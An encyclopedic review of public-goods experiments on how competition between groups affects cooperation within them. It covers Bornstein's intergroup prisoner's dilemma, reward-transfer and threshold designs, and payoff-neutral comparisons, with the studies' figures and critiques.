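# Intergroup competition and within-group cooperation in public-goods experiments

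## Public goods, free riding and contests between groups

A public goods experiment is a game played for real money in which each member of a small group decides how much of their own money to pay into a common fund. Economists and psychologists use it to study situations in which everyone gains from a shared effort but each person gains more by leaving the effort to others, such as paying for a village water system or joining a strike. Most of these experiments involve a single group. In a smaller number, two groups compete, and members usually give more to their own group than they would without a rival. Whether the extra giving is a good thing depends on how the money affects people, especially those in the other group.

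### The game with one group

The standard version is the linear public goods game, in which every unit paid into the fund has the same effect however much the fund already holds. In *Between-group competition and human cooperation* (Puurtinen and Mappes, 2008), each of four players receives 20 units, decides how many to pay in, and keeps the rest. The experimenter then doubles the fund and divides it equally among all four, including anyone who paid nothing.

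Suppose one player pays in a single unit. It becomes two units, and each of the four players receives half a unit. The giver has spent 1 and got back 0.5, a net loss of 0.5. The other three have gained 0.5 each at no cost, so the group as a whole is one unit richer. The amount that comes back to the giver personally from each unit, here 0.5, is the marginal return (the research literature often calls it the "marginal per capita return"). If the experimenter multiplies the fund by *a* and the group has *n* members, the marginal return is *a*/*n*, and a player who contributes *c* earns

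20 − *c* + (*a*/*n*) × (everything the group contributed).

Individual and group interests conflict whenever *a* is larger than 1 and the marginal return, *a*/*n*, is smaller than 1. Doubling the fund gives a marginal return of 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.2 in a group of ten.

If all four players keep everything, each ends with 20 units. If all four contribute everything, the fund of 80 becomes 160 and each ends with 40. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the fund of 60 becomes 120 and returns 30 to each player, so the three contributors end with 30 and the fourth with 50. The fourth player is free riding, which means sharing in the group's gains without contributing to them. A lone contributor does worst, ending with 10 units while the others end with 30 each. Whatever the others do, a player earns half a unit more by keeping a unit than by contributing it.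 Players who care only about their own earnings therefore contribute nothing, and four such players end with 20 units each when they could have had 40.

People contribute to public goods even though this reasoning, taken strictly, predicts that they will contribute nothing. In games played only once, they give around half of what they hold on average, according to the review *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), though the figure varies with the multiplier and the kind of participants. Over repeated rounds, contributions fall. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, observed this among Swiss university participants in groups of four with a marginal return of 0.4. In groups whose members saw their own earnings after each round, contributions fell from 49% of their money in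 the first round to 18% by the ninth. This decline was steeper than the average of 2.4 percentage points a round across the 237 games that Burton-Chellew and West (2021) compared in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*. Contributions rarely disappear altogether, as *The stability of conditional cooperation* notes. Groups left to themselves therefore tend to provide some of the public good, but much less than would be best for them.

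Researchers disagree about why giving falls. Many players seem to be conditional cooperators, who give if they expect others to give. *Sustaining cooperation in laboratory public goods experiments* (Chaudhuri, 2010) surveys the evidence that these players' contributions rise and fall with their beliefs about the group's average. On this account, they start out hopeful, then give less when they find that some groupmates are holding back. The competing account is that players begin confused and learn from their earnings that giving does not pay. Burton-Chellew and Guérin tried to separate the two by controlling what players saw. Giving fell faster among players who saw their own earnings than among players who saw only what their groupmates had given, which favours the learning account. In a preliminary round with computers for groupmates, where no other person could benefit, 82% of the participants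 still gave something. Their further claim, that information about groupmates has a negligible effect, has weaker support. The comparison was with only 21 groups that saw no information at all, and the estimated difference of 0.9 points a round was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, which does not show that there was no effect.

The dispute matters for interpreting experiments with a rival group. If confusion and learning account for even part of what people give, contributions could rise under competition simply because people have changed their beliefs, rightly or wrongly, about how much they gain by giving, and not because they have grown fonder of their own group.

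Contributions also vary widely between groups. Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, ran ten rounds with 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages and found that contributions separated early into a high path and a low path and seldom converged afterwards. Groups in which about 60% of the members gave more than the norm in the opening rounds were very likely to end on the high path. Some groups therefore keep giving without a rival. A study comparing competing groups with isolated ones needs enough groups to rule out chance differences in the first few rounds as the explanation for its results.

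### A second group and a third interest

Game models of conflict have often treated each side as a single player, whether the sides were superpowers or a union and an employer. In *The Effects of Intragroup Communication on Intergroup Cooperation*, Goren and Bornstein modelled each side as a collection of people who decide separately. This makes the conflict a team game, one of the family of games that Bornstein (2002) classified in *Intergroup Conflict*. They chose this model because whatever a side wins, such as territory or a pay rise, is a public good for its members, including those who did not take part. They cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes on soldiers in a large battle. Each soldier can reasonably conclude that he is better off taking no chances, whatever his comrades do, but if they all act on that conclusion, they are routed, which is worse for all of them.

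With one group there are two interests, the individual's and the group's. A second group adds a third, the total earnings of all the players on both sides, which may differ from what is good for either group. Goren and Bornstein studied a team game, the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, in which the three interests conflict as sharply as possible. Each player earns more by not contributing, whatever anybody else does. Each group does better if all its members contribute than if none do, whatever the other group does. But every player is worse off when everyone on both sides contributes than when nobody does.

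The word "cooperation" is ambiguous in such a game, because a player who holds back is both free riding on teammates and sparing the other group. Goren and Bornstein point out that low contributions can therefore mean either that both groups failed to mobilise their members or that the two groups made peace.

### What a contribution does to the other side

Not every game between groups has this structure. Several games can be played by two groups of four with 20 units each, where, as before, each contributed unit returns two units to the giver's own group, shared equally. These games differ only in where those two units come from.

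- A *productive* contribution works as in the one-group game. The experimenter adds the extra unit, standing in for real production, and the other group loses nothing.
- A *transferring* contribution produces nothing new. The extra unit comes out of the other group's earnings.
- A *wasteful* contribution goes on fighting, which uses it up. Both of the units that the giver's group receives come out of the other group's earnings.

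| Effect of one contributed unit | Giver | Giver's three teammates together | Other group together | All eight players together | Each player's earnings if all eight contribute everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productive | −0.5 | +1.5 | 0 | +1 | 40 |
| Transferring | −0.5 | +1.5 | −1 | 0 | 20 |
| Wasteful | −0.5 | +1.5 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

If nobody contributes, every player ends with 20 units in all three games. Compared with that, full contribution by both groups doubles everyone's earnings in one game, leaves them unchanged in another and reduces them to zero in the third. Yet in all three, each contributed unit costs the giver half a unit and brings the giver's three teammates one and a half units between them. A player who considered only these effects within the group could not tell the games apart, and neither could a researcher who recorded only how much people gave.

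Suppose that the presence of a rival raises the average contribution in both groups from 10 units to 15. Average earnings rise from 30 units to 35 where contributions are productive, stay at 20 where they only transfer earnings, and fall from 10 to 5 where they are wasteful. In all three cases, it would be true to report that competition increased cooperation within groups by half, but the increase makes the groups better off overall only where contributions are productive. The interpretation of each experiment therefore depends on which kind of contribution it used.

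In the transferring game, the two groups together gain nothing from contributing, but unequal contributions can leave one group much better off than the other. If one group contributes everything and the other contributes nothing, each member of the first ends with 40 units and each member of the second with none. A group that expects the other to contribute therefore has good reason to contribute too.

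Many situations mix the three kinds. Puurtinen and Mappes note that dealings between groups can benefit both, as in profitable trade, or harm both, as in a war without a clear winner. In the team game of Kugler et al. (2010), contributions both create a good inside the team and help the team win a prize. In a pure group contest, such as the one in *In-Group Versus Out-Group Preferences in Intergroup Conflict* (2025), effort only raises a group's chance of winning a prize that the winners share. Effort adds nothing to the prize, and if both groups double theirs, their chances of winning don't change.

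The table also holds the giver's own loss constant at half a unit, though real experiments often change it. A reward for outdoing the other group can raise the marginal return. If the return reaches 1, the giver loses nothing by contributing, and above 1 a purely selfish player would contribute everything. People who give more under such a rule may be responding only to the payoffs, so experiments need to separate a rival group's effect on incentives from its effect on loyalty.

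### Parochial cooperation and parochial altruism

Parochial cooperation means contributing to one's own group but not to a wider public that includes the other group. Gross, Méder and colleagues (2023), in *The evolution of universal cooperation*, contrast it with universal cooperation, which benefits members of all groups, and with free riding. In their game, a unit given to one's own group of four becomes 2 units, a marginal return of 0.5 per member. A unit given to a fund for both groups, eight people in all, becomes 3 units, a marginal return of 0.375 per member. *The effect of punishment on cooperation in a multilevel public goods game* calls a good that benefits only one group a local public good and one that benefits everybody a global public good.

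With these payoffs, parochial cooperation needs no ill will. The giver's own group receives 2 units from a local contribution and only 1.5 from a global one, so a loyal member has reason to give locally even though the global fund creates more in total. A local contribution takes nothing from the other group, which only misses the 1.5 units it would have received from a global one. Favouring insiders in this sense seems to be very common. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* reports that people cooperated more with their compatriots than with foreigners, to a similar degree in all the countries studied. This is evidence of favouritism, but it doesn't show that people wish to harm foreigners.

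According to the parochial altruism hypothesis, generosity towards one's own group and hostility towards other groups go together because they evolved together. Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016), in *Parochial Altruism*, trace the idea to Darwin, who thought that more cooperative groups had better chances of survival in a violent past. Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles showed in 2007 that the two traits could have evolved together, under certain assumptions about how frequent and brutal ancestral conflicts were and what strategic form they took. Rusch and colleagues judge the evidence for those assumptions to be mixed, so it is still open whether the traits did evolve together.

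Some authors do not separate favouring one's own group from hostility towards outsiders. *Sustainability, behavior patterns and crises* (2025), for example, uses "parochial cooperation" to cover both trust and cooperation within one's own group and a willingness to fight rival groups. Under this definition, any sign that people favour their own group also looks like a sign of hostility towards outsiders, although the link between the two is a hypothesis. The research summarised in *Intergroup Conflict as a By-Product of Parochial Prosociality* gives a reason to keep them separate. Some participants accepted harm to another group because the harmful option brought their own group a larger or more equal return. Being harmed then gave people a motive to retaliate, so hostility can be a result of conflict as well as a cause. Where contributions are transferring or wasteful, the same contribution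 helps one group and hurts the other, so its size alone cannot show which effect the giver wanted.

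## The intergroup prisoner's dilemma

Much of the laboratory evidence on team games comes from the research programme of Gary Bornstein, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. It began with Amnon Rapoport and Bornstein's 1987 paper on groups that compete to provide a public good for their members, and Bornstein reviewed the results in 2003. Two-person games leave out free riding within each side, while ordinary many-player games have no opposing side. In *Team Games as Models of Intergroup Conflicts*, Bornstein and Hurwitz (1993) argued that behaviour within groups and conflict between them have to be studied together, because the conflict creates the need for collective action inside each group, and each group's success in mobilising its members decides who wins.

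Bornstein introduced the intergroup prisoner's dilemma in 1992 as one of several team games, and he came to use it most. In *The Intergroup Prisoner's Dilemma Game as a Model of Intergroup Conflict*, Bornstein (2001) lists what he wanted to learn from it: whether a real conflict raises cooperation inside groups, what motivates people to take part, whether a group of separate decision makers behaves differently from a united group or a lone individual, and how such conflicts end.

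### The payoffs

In the version that Bornstein and Meyrav Ben-Yossef used in 1994, two groups of three people play against each other. Each player receives 5 Israeli shekels and either keeps all of it or contributes all of it. Every member of a group then receives the same bonus, contributor or not, and its size depends on which group has more contributors. If the numbers are equal, the bonus is 9 shekels for everyone. Each contributor by which a group leads adds 3 shekels to the bonus of each of its members and takes 3 from each member of the other group. The bonus therefore runs from 0, for a group that trails by three, to 18, for a group that leads by three. A player in group A earns

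9 + 3 × (contributors in A − contributors in B), plus 5 if the player kept the money.

A player who contributes gives up 5 shekels and raises his own bonus by 3, so he loses 2 whatever the other five players do. For example, if both his teammates contribute and no opponent does, he earns 18 shekels by contributing and 20 by keeping his money.

The same contribution benefits the group as a whole, because it costs 5 shekels and adds 3 to each of the three members' bonuses, 9 in all. The table shows what each member earns when all three make the same choice.

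| | Nobody in the other group contributes | Everybody in the other group contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in own group contributes | 14 | 5 |
| Everybody in own group contributes | 18 | 9 |

Full contribution beats no contribution by 4 shekels a head in both columns, so a group that could act as one would always contribute.

Each contribution reduces the six players' combined earnings by the 5 shekels contributed. It brings 9 shekels to the contributor's group, but these come out of the other group's bonuses, so the six bonuses always add up to 54. If all six players keep their money, they earn 14 shekels each, but if they all contribute it, they earn only 9. Contributions in this game are therefore wasteful in the sense of the previous section.

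### The 1994 experiment

Bornstein and Ben-Yossef compared this game with a prisoner's dilemma played within a single group. The private cost of contributing and the benefit to the group were the same in both, but contributing in the single-group game harmed nobody outside the group. A selfish player has the same reason to keep the money in both games, and a player who cares only about the group has the same reason to contribute, so these incentives cannot explain any difference in contribution rates between the games.

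The size of the payoffs could still be a cause. The bonus in the intergroup game can range from 0 to 18 shekels, whereas three people whose contributions are worth 3 shekels each can change their own bonus by only 9. No one single-group game covers the same range, so Bornstein and Ben-Yossef ran two, one with high payoffs and one with low. *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, which reports a later experiment with the same design, explains that using both controls for the absolute amounts at stake.

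The participants were 90 male students at the Hebrew University, in cohorts of six. Five cohorts played the intergroup game, five the high-payoff single-group game and five the low-payoff one. Participants could not talk to each other. In a seminar presentation of the experiment, *Cooperation in Intergroup and Single-Group Social Dilemmas*, Dengler and Mahl give the average number of contributions as 5.47 in the intergroup game, 3.07 in the low-payoff control and 2.37 in the high-payoff control. They do not state the maximum, so these figures cannot be converted to percentages, but people contributed about 1.8 times as often in the intergroup game as in the low-payoff control and 2.3 times as often as in the high-payoff control. The two controls did not differ significantly, so payoff size is unlikely to explain the higher contributions in the intergroup game.

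Surprisingly, the students contributed more in the intergroup game, where contributions destroyed money, than in the single-group game, where they created it. Someone who wanted to make everybody richer would have done the reverse. Dengler and Mahl mention two possible motives, identification with the group and a wish to come out ahead of the other one, but the design cannot distinguish between them. A later version of the game, which Bornstein helped to create, does so by adding a way to help one's own group without harming the other.

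Beliefs may also have played a part. Players in the intergroup game expected significantly higher contributions from their teammates, their opponents and all participants than players in the control games. Higher expectations do not change the 2-shekel loss, but they would lead conditional cooperators to give more. The rival group could therefore have raised contributions by making players more optimistic about their teammates, without changing how much they cared about them. Bornstein and Erev (1994), in *The Enhancing Effect of Intergroup Competition on Group Performance*, review three experiments, including a field experiment with orange pickers, and conclude that at least part of the increase comes from motivation rather than the payoff structure.

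### A larger experiment that did not find the difference

Ninety male students from one university, only 30 of whom played the intergroup game, are a small basis for a general claim. Weisel and Zultan repeated the comparison in Jena, Germany, in *Social Motives in Intergroup Conflict*. Their experiment had 444 participants and also included an asymmetric version in which only one group could harm the other. They multiplied the original payoffs by ten. A contributor gave up 50 points and each of the three group members received 30, so the contributor lost 20 overall. In the intergroup game, each contribution also took 30 points from each member of the other group.

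They described the game in two ways. Half of the sessions used Bornstein and Ben-Yossef's presentation, a table in which earnings depend on the difference between the two groups' contributions. In those sessions, 38.3% of participants contributed in the single-group game and 41.7% in the intergroup game, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. If one holds the single-group rate fixed and takes the regression estimate's standard error at face value, the intergroup rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 60%, which allows for a sizeable increase but hardly a doubling.

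In the other sessions, the instructions explained how each contribution affected each individual in both groups. The payoffs were identical, but the presence of a rival group cut contributions from 41.7% to 22.2%. Weisel and Zultan explain the contrast by suggesting that people who see their group as threatened do what is good for the group, while people who feel personally threatened look after themselves. They had not predicted this effect of personal threat, and they present it as a hypothesis for further tests. *Perceived Level of Threat and Cooperation*, a later review, adds field research on how people respond to wars and natural threats, but describes that evidence as correlational and open to other explanations.

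Weisel and Zultan suggest that the 1994 difference failed to reappear because of who took part. They measured how much each person was willing to give up for the benefit of others, and with the original presentation the most generous people did contribute more in the intergroup game than in the single-group game. Israeli students in the 1990s may have included more such people than German students recruited two decades later. This is plausible, but nobody measured generosity in 1994, and in the German data the link between generosity and the effect of a rival is statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level. The explanation also fits poorly with a 1999 study by Probst and colleagues, in which a rival group raised contributions only among people who agreed with statements such as "winning is everything". Both studies suggest that the average response to a rival depends heavily on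 the participants.

The 1994 experiment still shows that a rival group can raise contributions when private incentives stay the same. It does not establish that a rival group usually has this effect, or that contributions normally come close to doubling.

### Fear, greed and the other team games

In the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, a group may compete out of greed or fear. Competing raises each member's earnings from 14 to 18 shekels if the other group holds back (greed) and from 5 to 9 if the other group competes (fear). Real conflicts may contain only one of these motives, and two other team games each isolate one. Bornstein and Gilula, in *Between-Group Communication and Conflict Resolution in Assurance and Chicken Games*, describe the assurance game as a conflict driven purely by fear and the chicken game as one driven purely by greed, and used both to study talks between groups.

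Changing one number in the payoff table is enough to produce each game. Suppose a group that competes against a peaceful rival earns 12 shekels per member instead of 18. It then prefers to leave such a rival alone and keep its 14, but it still wants to compete against a rival that competes. This is an assurance game. It fits two states that would both rather stay disarmed, but neither wants to be the only one without weapons.

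If the 18-shekel payoff is restored but everyone earns 2 shekels instead of 9 when both groups compete, the result is a game of chicken. A group does better to give in and take 5 if its rival is determined to compete, and to compete and take 18 if its rival will give in. Each side therefore tries to convince the other that it will not yield.

| Team game | Best choice if the other group holds back | Best choice if the other group competes | Reason to compete |
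|---|---|---|---|
| Intergroup prisoner's dilemma | Compete | Compete | Greed and fear |
| Assurance | Hold back | Compete | Fear |
| Chicken | Compete | Hold back | Greed |

Bornstein, Budescu and Zamir (1996), in *Cooperation in Intergroup, N-Person and Two-Person Games of Chicken*, propose chicken as a model of military confrontations and industrial disputes in which both sides make threats and, if neither yields, the resulting war or strike is disastrous for both. Their version has a game of chicken within each team as well as between the teams. They compared competing teams of two with two competing individuals and with a single group of four individuals. Before each round, players could signal whether they meant to cooperate. The competing teams cooperated considerably less than players in either of the other games. Because the single group of four faced a coordination problem of the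 same size, Bornstein and his co-authors attribute most of the competitiveness to the structure of the conflict rather than the number of people.

The programme also included an intergroup public goods game, in which the group with more contributors wins a fixed prize for all its members. A single contribution can turn a tie into a win, so even a selfish player sometimes gains by contributing. This is never true in the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, and the difference becomes important when people play more than once.

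### What happens when the game is repeated

Bornstein and Ben-Yossef's students had no chance to learn from earlier rounds. In *Experimental study of repeated team-games*, Bornstein, Winter and Goren had participants play either the intergroup or the single-group dilemma for 40 rounds. At first, people contributed more when they had a rival group, as in Bornstein and Ben-Yossef's 1994 experiment. Contributions then fell, and the difference between the games disappeared. Bornstein, Winter and Goren (1997) review both experiments in *Cooperation in Intergroup and Single-Group Prisoner's Dilemma Games* and conclude that players gradually learn how the payoffs work. Computer simulations of players who repeat whatever has paid off before support this interpretation.

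If people stop contributing in the intergroup prisoner's dilemma because they learn that it does not pay, they should keep contributing in the intergroup public goods game, where it sometimes does. In *The Effect of Repeated Play in the IPG and IPD Team Games*, Bornstein, Erev and Goren (1994) found that contributions did hold steady in the public goods game, at about twice the level of the prisoner's dilemma, where they declined. The researchers found little sign that players responded to what the other group had done.

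In the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, everyone is better off when contributions decline, and this can happen without anyone intending it. Goren and Bornstein wanted to distinguish such a decline from one that groups bring about deliberately, by holding back as long as the other group does. They reasoned that groups could do this only if their members could coordinate. They had 120 students play 60 rounds in cohorts of six, without telling them how many rounds there would be. In ten cohorts, nobody could talk. In the other ten, teammates discussed the game among themselves before every round but never spoke to the other team.

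Without discussion, people contributed 25% of the time overall, and the rate drifted down but did not settle at zero. With discussion, they contributed 63% of the time. On average, discussion within groups moved people away from the outcome that was best for everyone.

Almost none of the ten cohorts that talked were close to that average. In four of them, both teams eventually stopped contributing. In three, they ended at or near full contribution, and in the other three they stayed in between. Total earnings in the last 30 rounds could range from 540 points, if everybody always contributed, to 900, if nobody ever did. Three of the four cohorts that stopped contributing earned the full 900, and the fourth got 85% of the way from 540 to 900. The three cohorts that ended at or near full contribution got no more than about 11% of the way.

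Teams in the peaceful cohorts followed an all-or-nothing version of tit for tat, the strategy of answering each move in kind. After a round in which no opponent had contributed, only 4% of their members contributed, but after a round in which at least one had, 86% did. In the competitive cohorts, 87% contributed even after the other team had contributed nothing. These figures probably overstate how closely the peaceful teams responded to each other, because a cohort that moved from a long war to a long peace would show the same pattern even if something else had caused the change. The recorded discussions are better evidence of intent. Members of the peaceful teams talked more often about the outcome that was best for both sides, and more often assumed that their opponents had worked it out too.

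A team that wanted peace had to signal it clearly, and the signals that worked were sudden drops from three contributors to none, often kept up for another round. In one cohort, a team went from three contributors to one and the other team followed. The partial truce lasted for some time, until one team raised its contributions and the game ended in full conflict. Goren and Bornstein suggest that opponents can mistake a small reduction for free riding. A team has good reason to press its advantage if it thinks its opponents have stopped cooperating with each other, and to accept the offer if it believes they could all retaliate.

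Goren and Bornstein conclude from this that only cohesive groups can reach a lasting peace with each other. Nobody in the peaceful cohorts voiced distrust of a teammate, which fits the claim. But distrust was also rare almost everywhere else, and a single team produced 42 of the roughly 50 such remarks in the intermediate cohorts. Cohesion also did not guarantee peace, since the teams that stayed in full conflict were mobilising nearly all their members. The peaceful teams expressed competitive intentions towards their opponents about as often as the others did, and many of them worked out that stopping was in their own interest.

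## Rewards for outdoing another group, and whether rivalry is needed

In the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, contributions leave the two groups poorer overall. A rival group can also raise contributions to a fund that makes people richer. In many such experiments, however, the group that outdoes the other gets a reward. Several researchers have tried to find out whether the reward or the rivalry raises contributions.

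### A transfer from the poorer group to the richer one

Puurtinen and Mappes had 192 students at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland play two games for ten rounds each. One was the standard game described earlier, in which each player had 20 units and contributions to the fund were doubled. The other game added a randomly chosen rival for each group. After the fund paid out, the group with higher total earnings received twice the difference between the two groups' totals, and the other group lost the same amount. Members of each group shared the gain or loss equally.

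The students stayed anonymous and could not talk. The computer reshuffled the groups after every round so that nobody played the same game with the same people again. Players therefore could not build a reputation or repay a teammate's generosity later.

The transfer removes the private cost of contributing. Suppose a player contributes one more unit. As in the standard game, he gives up 1 unit and gets 0.5 back from the fund, and his group as a whole becomes one unit richer. The difference between the groups therefore shifts by one unit in his group's favour and the transfer shifts by two, which is worth half a unit to each of the four members. The player's own result is

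−1 + 2/4 + 2/4 = 0.

This holds whether the contributor's group is ahead or behind, because a contribution reduces a trailing group's loss by as much as it increases a leading group's gain.

| Effect of one contributed unit | Giver | Giver's three teammates together | Other group together | All eight players together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard game | −0.5 | +1.5 | 0 | +1 |
| With the transfer | 0 | +3 | −2 | +1 |

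A selfish player has no reason to prefer one contribution to another in the competitive game. Cárdenas and Mantilla (2015), in *Between-group competition, intra-group cooperation and relative performance*, list contributing nothing as the only equilibrium (a set of choices that no player could improve on alone), but the game's payoffs don't support that. If the transfer were three times the difference, a contributor would gain a quarter of a unit for each unit given, and selfish players would contribute everything. Some temptation to free ride remains, because a player who keeps a unit still finishes one unit ahead of a teammate who contributes it.

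Over ten rounds, students earned an average of 333 units with competition and 251 without. Each contributed unit adds one unit to the players' combined earnings and the transfers cancel out, so average earnings per round are 20 units plus the average contribution. Students must therefore have contributed an average of about 13.3 of their 20 units per round with competition (two thirds) and about 5.1 without it (a quarter). Contributions fell from round to round in the standard game but stayed nearly constant in the competitive one.

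Half of the sessions began with the standard game and half with the competitive one. Students gave more in the competitive game when they played it second, and Puurtinen and Mappes suspect this was because low earnings in the standard game had frustrated them.

Total earnings rose because the fund was productive and the transfer only moved money between groups. In the earlier table's terms, contributions here are partly productive and partly transferring, and none are wasted. If both groups contribute everything, there is no difference to transfer and every player earns 40 units. But if one group contributes everything and the other nothing, the transfer is 160 units, which leaves each contributor with 80 units and each member of the other group with a loss of 20.

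After both games, the students rated their feelings by marking positions on a line, scored from 0 to 100. They saw their group mates more as collaborators in the competitive game and more as competitors in the standard one. Their anger at teammates who had contributed less than they had was 14.2 points higher under competition. Their guilt at earning more than the others was low in both games but 4.9 points higher under competition. Puurtinen and Mappes take this as a sign that people have emotional mechanisms that support cooperation when their group is in conflict with another.

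Free riding does teammates twice as much harm in the competitive game, which suggests a simpler explanation for at least some of the anger. When a teammate keeps a unit, each of the others loses a whole unit, compared with half a unit in the standard game. The students also gave their answers after seeing how much more people contributed under competition. Their view of teammates as collaborators may therefore have resulted from the extra cooperation rather than caused it.

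The main result has the same problem, because the competitive game introduced a rival group and also reduced the private cost of contributing from 0.5 to zero. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a third game with no rival group in which contributing also cost the giver nothing.

### The same reward without a rival

Jordan, Jordan and Rand (2017), in *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation*, ran experiments that separate the effect of a reward from the effect of a rival, although for a different kind of reward. They point out that when groups compete for a prize, the rival's total acts as a threshold that a group must pass to win. People might give more because there is a threshold to pass, whether or not a competitor sets it.

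They recruited 2,828 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, for four studies. Each participant made a single decision in a group of ten. They had 30 units, worth a cent each, and the experimenters doubled the fund and shared it equally, for a marginal return of 0.2. The control game offered no prize, and there were up to three ways of winning one:

- In the *competition*, two groups played for a prize of 10 units per member, and the group that contributed more won it.
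- With a *social threshold*, a group won the prize by contributing more than another group had contributed earlier. The earlier group lost nothing.
- With a *non-social threshold*, a group won by passing a randomly chosen benchmark, and there was no other group at all.

The table gives the average share of their money that participants contributed.

| Study | Control | Competition | Social threshold | Non-social threshold |
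|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 65% | 70% | not included |
| 2: participants with a threshold know it is usually about 200 of 300 units | 54% | 72% | 75% | 71% |
| 3: the control group also hears of a typical total of 200 | 59% | 74% | 69% | 72% |
| 4: the winners get a "gold-star contributor" label instead of money | 58% | 71% | 72% | 72% |

People gave 13 to 18 percentage points more in the competition than in the control game, but they gave just as much when they only had to pass a threshold as when they competed. Study 3 also rules out the idea that they were simply aiming for 200, because the control group heard that figure without the prospect of a prize and still gave less than people in the other conditions.

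Finding no difference can mean that the sample was too small, so Jordan and colleagues pooled all four studies. The pooled data gave an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 4.84 points between the competition and the two thresholds combined. If a rival has any additional effect in this game, it is probably much smaller than the threshold's effect.

The threshold probably does not work mainly by appealing to self-interest. Each contributed unit costs the giver 0.8 units, so giving 15 costs 12, which is more than the 10 units the giver could personally win even if the contribution were certain to decide the outcome. A selfish player would never give more than 10 of the 30 units, yet participants with a threshold gave about 21 on average. But the prize is worth 100 units to the whole group, so people who care about the group have a further reason to contribute. In the fourth study, people still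 gave more even though there was no money to win. "Incentive" therefore has to include wanting to help one's group reach a goal, and even wanting a gold star.

Majolo and Romero (2018), in a commentary on *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation*, object that separating thresholds from competition is artificial. In nature, they argue, every competition contains a threshold, because what an animal needs to win depends on its opponents. A red deer stag's mating chances, for example, depend on the size of his antlers relative to his rivals'. If so, there would have been no selection for separate responses to thresholds and to competition. This is a fair objection to using the experiments to argue about human evolution. But Majolo and Romero accept that thresholds also exist outside competition, as when an animal is safe from predators only above a certain height in a tree.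 Their argument also doesn't change the practical finding that people in these experiments cooperated as much for a prize without a rival as for a prize with one.

The rival did reduce people's goodwill towards outsiders. After making their decision, participants rated how happy they would be if a member of the other group won money in a future study, and how happy they would be if that person lost money. Jordan and colleagues measured goodwill as the first rating minus the second. Goodwill towards outsiders averaged 0.07 after the competition and between 0.13 and 0.17 in the other conditions. Goodwill towards members of one's own group was slightly higher wherever there was a prize to win, with or without a rival. Even after competing, people on average still preferred outsiders to win money rather than lose it.

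These results do not apply directly to Puurtinen and Mappes's game, although Jordan and colleagues include it among the experiments they reinterpret. The transfer in that game grows steadily with the difference between the groups, with no threshold. The case for an incentive effect there rests on the lower private cost of contributing. The online participants also played only once and decided without knowing how the other group had done, so a rivalry that builds up as groups watch each other would not have appeared.

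### Letting groups see each other's results

The opposite approach leaves the payoffs alone and adds only a comparison with another group. Böhm and Rockenbach (2013) did this in *The Inter-Group Comparison*, with 216 students at the University of Erfurt in Germany. The students played 20 rounds in fixed groups of either three (with a marginal return of 0.7) or four (0.4). After each round, all students saw their own group's average contribution. Some also saw the average of one other group, which could not affect their earnings.

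Students who saw the other group's average contributed about 40% more overall, and the increase appeared in groups of both sizes. In the first round, before there was anything to compare, everyone gave about half of their money. Contributions then declined over the 20 rounds in every condition except the groups of three that saw another group's average.

Böhm and Rockenbach also estimated how players adjusted their contributions from one round to the next. Players who had given more than their group mates cut their contribution by about 0.67 tokens for each token of difference, as one would expect of conditional cooperators. They also raised it by 0.28 tokens for each token their group trailed the other group, or lowered it by 0.15 for each token their group led. These estimates imply that a player who gave three tokens more than their group mates, in a group whose average was three tokens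 below the other group's, would cut about two tokens because of the group mates and add about 0.8 because of the other group, for a net cut of about 1.2 tokens.

Böhm and Rockenbach describe the motive as a desire to be ahead of the other group. However, members of leading groups then gave less, which looks more like a wish not to fall behind. The figures may also overstate the response, since a group that happened to give unusually little in one round would tend to give more in the next anyway. This does not affect the 40% difference between students who could see another group and those who could not.

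Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West had reported a similar effect in 2012. As Cárdenas and Mantilla describe the experiment, some players learned how their group was doing compared with other groups, while the control players learned how individuals were doing within their own group. Those who learned about other groups contributed more. This design makes it hard to tell how much the group scores raised contributions and how much the individual scores lowered them. Böhm and Rockenbach avoided this problem by showing all players their own group's results and only some players the other group's average.

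In *The Evolutionary Benefits of Cooperation*, an article for a general audience, West calls it "a very repeatable result" that people cooperate more when experimenters emphasise group competition, even if the cash payments do not depend on it. He interprets this as a trace of a past in which groups competed for resources. A payoff-neutral comparison is good evidence that people respond to more than money, but it does not show why they respond. Players also learn from another group's average how much people like them are willing to give. A group that sees others doing better may raise its contributions without feeling any rivalry, because its members have learned that more is possible.

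Comparison can also make cooperation more fragile. Böhm, Rockenbach and Zimmermann (2018), in *United we stand, divided we fall*, studied groups whose members knew they received a lower return from cooperating than the comparison group. The wish not to lag behind still encouraged them to contribute, but they cut their contributions more sharply when their own teammates free rode, especially if they thought the two groups' contributions were not comparable.

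### Low-ranked people and low-ranked groups

In Cárdenas and Mantilla's own experiment, 144 participants in Bogotá saw two rankings after every round, one of everyone in the session by individual earnings and one of its six groups by total earnings. The groups had three, four or five members and stayed together for 20 rounds. Each participant received 10 tokens per round. Keeping a token earned the participant 100 pesos, while contributing it produced 150 pesos for the group to share.

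For the first ten rounds, the rankings had no effect on payments. Contributions averaged 3.4 tokens and fell from 4.5 in the first round to 2.4 in the tenth. Seeing the rankings did not prevent the usual decline, but it may have slowed it. Testing that would require a comparison group that saw no rankings, which the experiment lacked.

For the last ten rounds, the experimenters multiplied each person's earnings by a number that depended on their group's rank. From first place to last, the multipliers were 2, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0. If all six groups are tied, each has a multiplier of 1, and even a selfish player gains by contributing one more token, because it puts their group in first place and doubles its earnings. The only equilibrium in which everyone does the same thing is for everyone to contribute everything. Contributions rose to an average of 7.3 tokens, and by the last round 55%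 of participants were contributing all ten.

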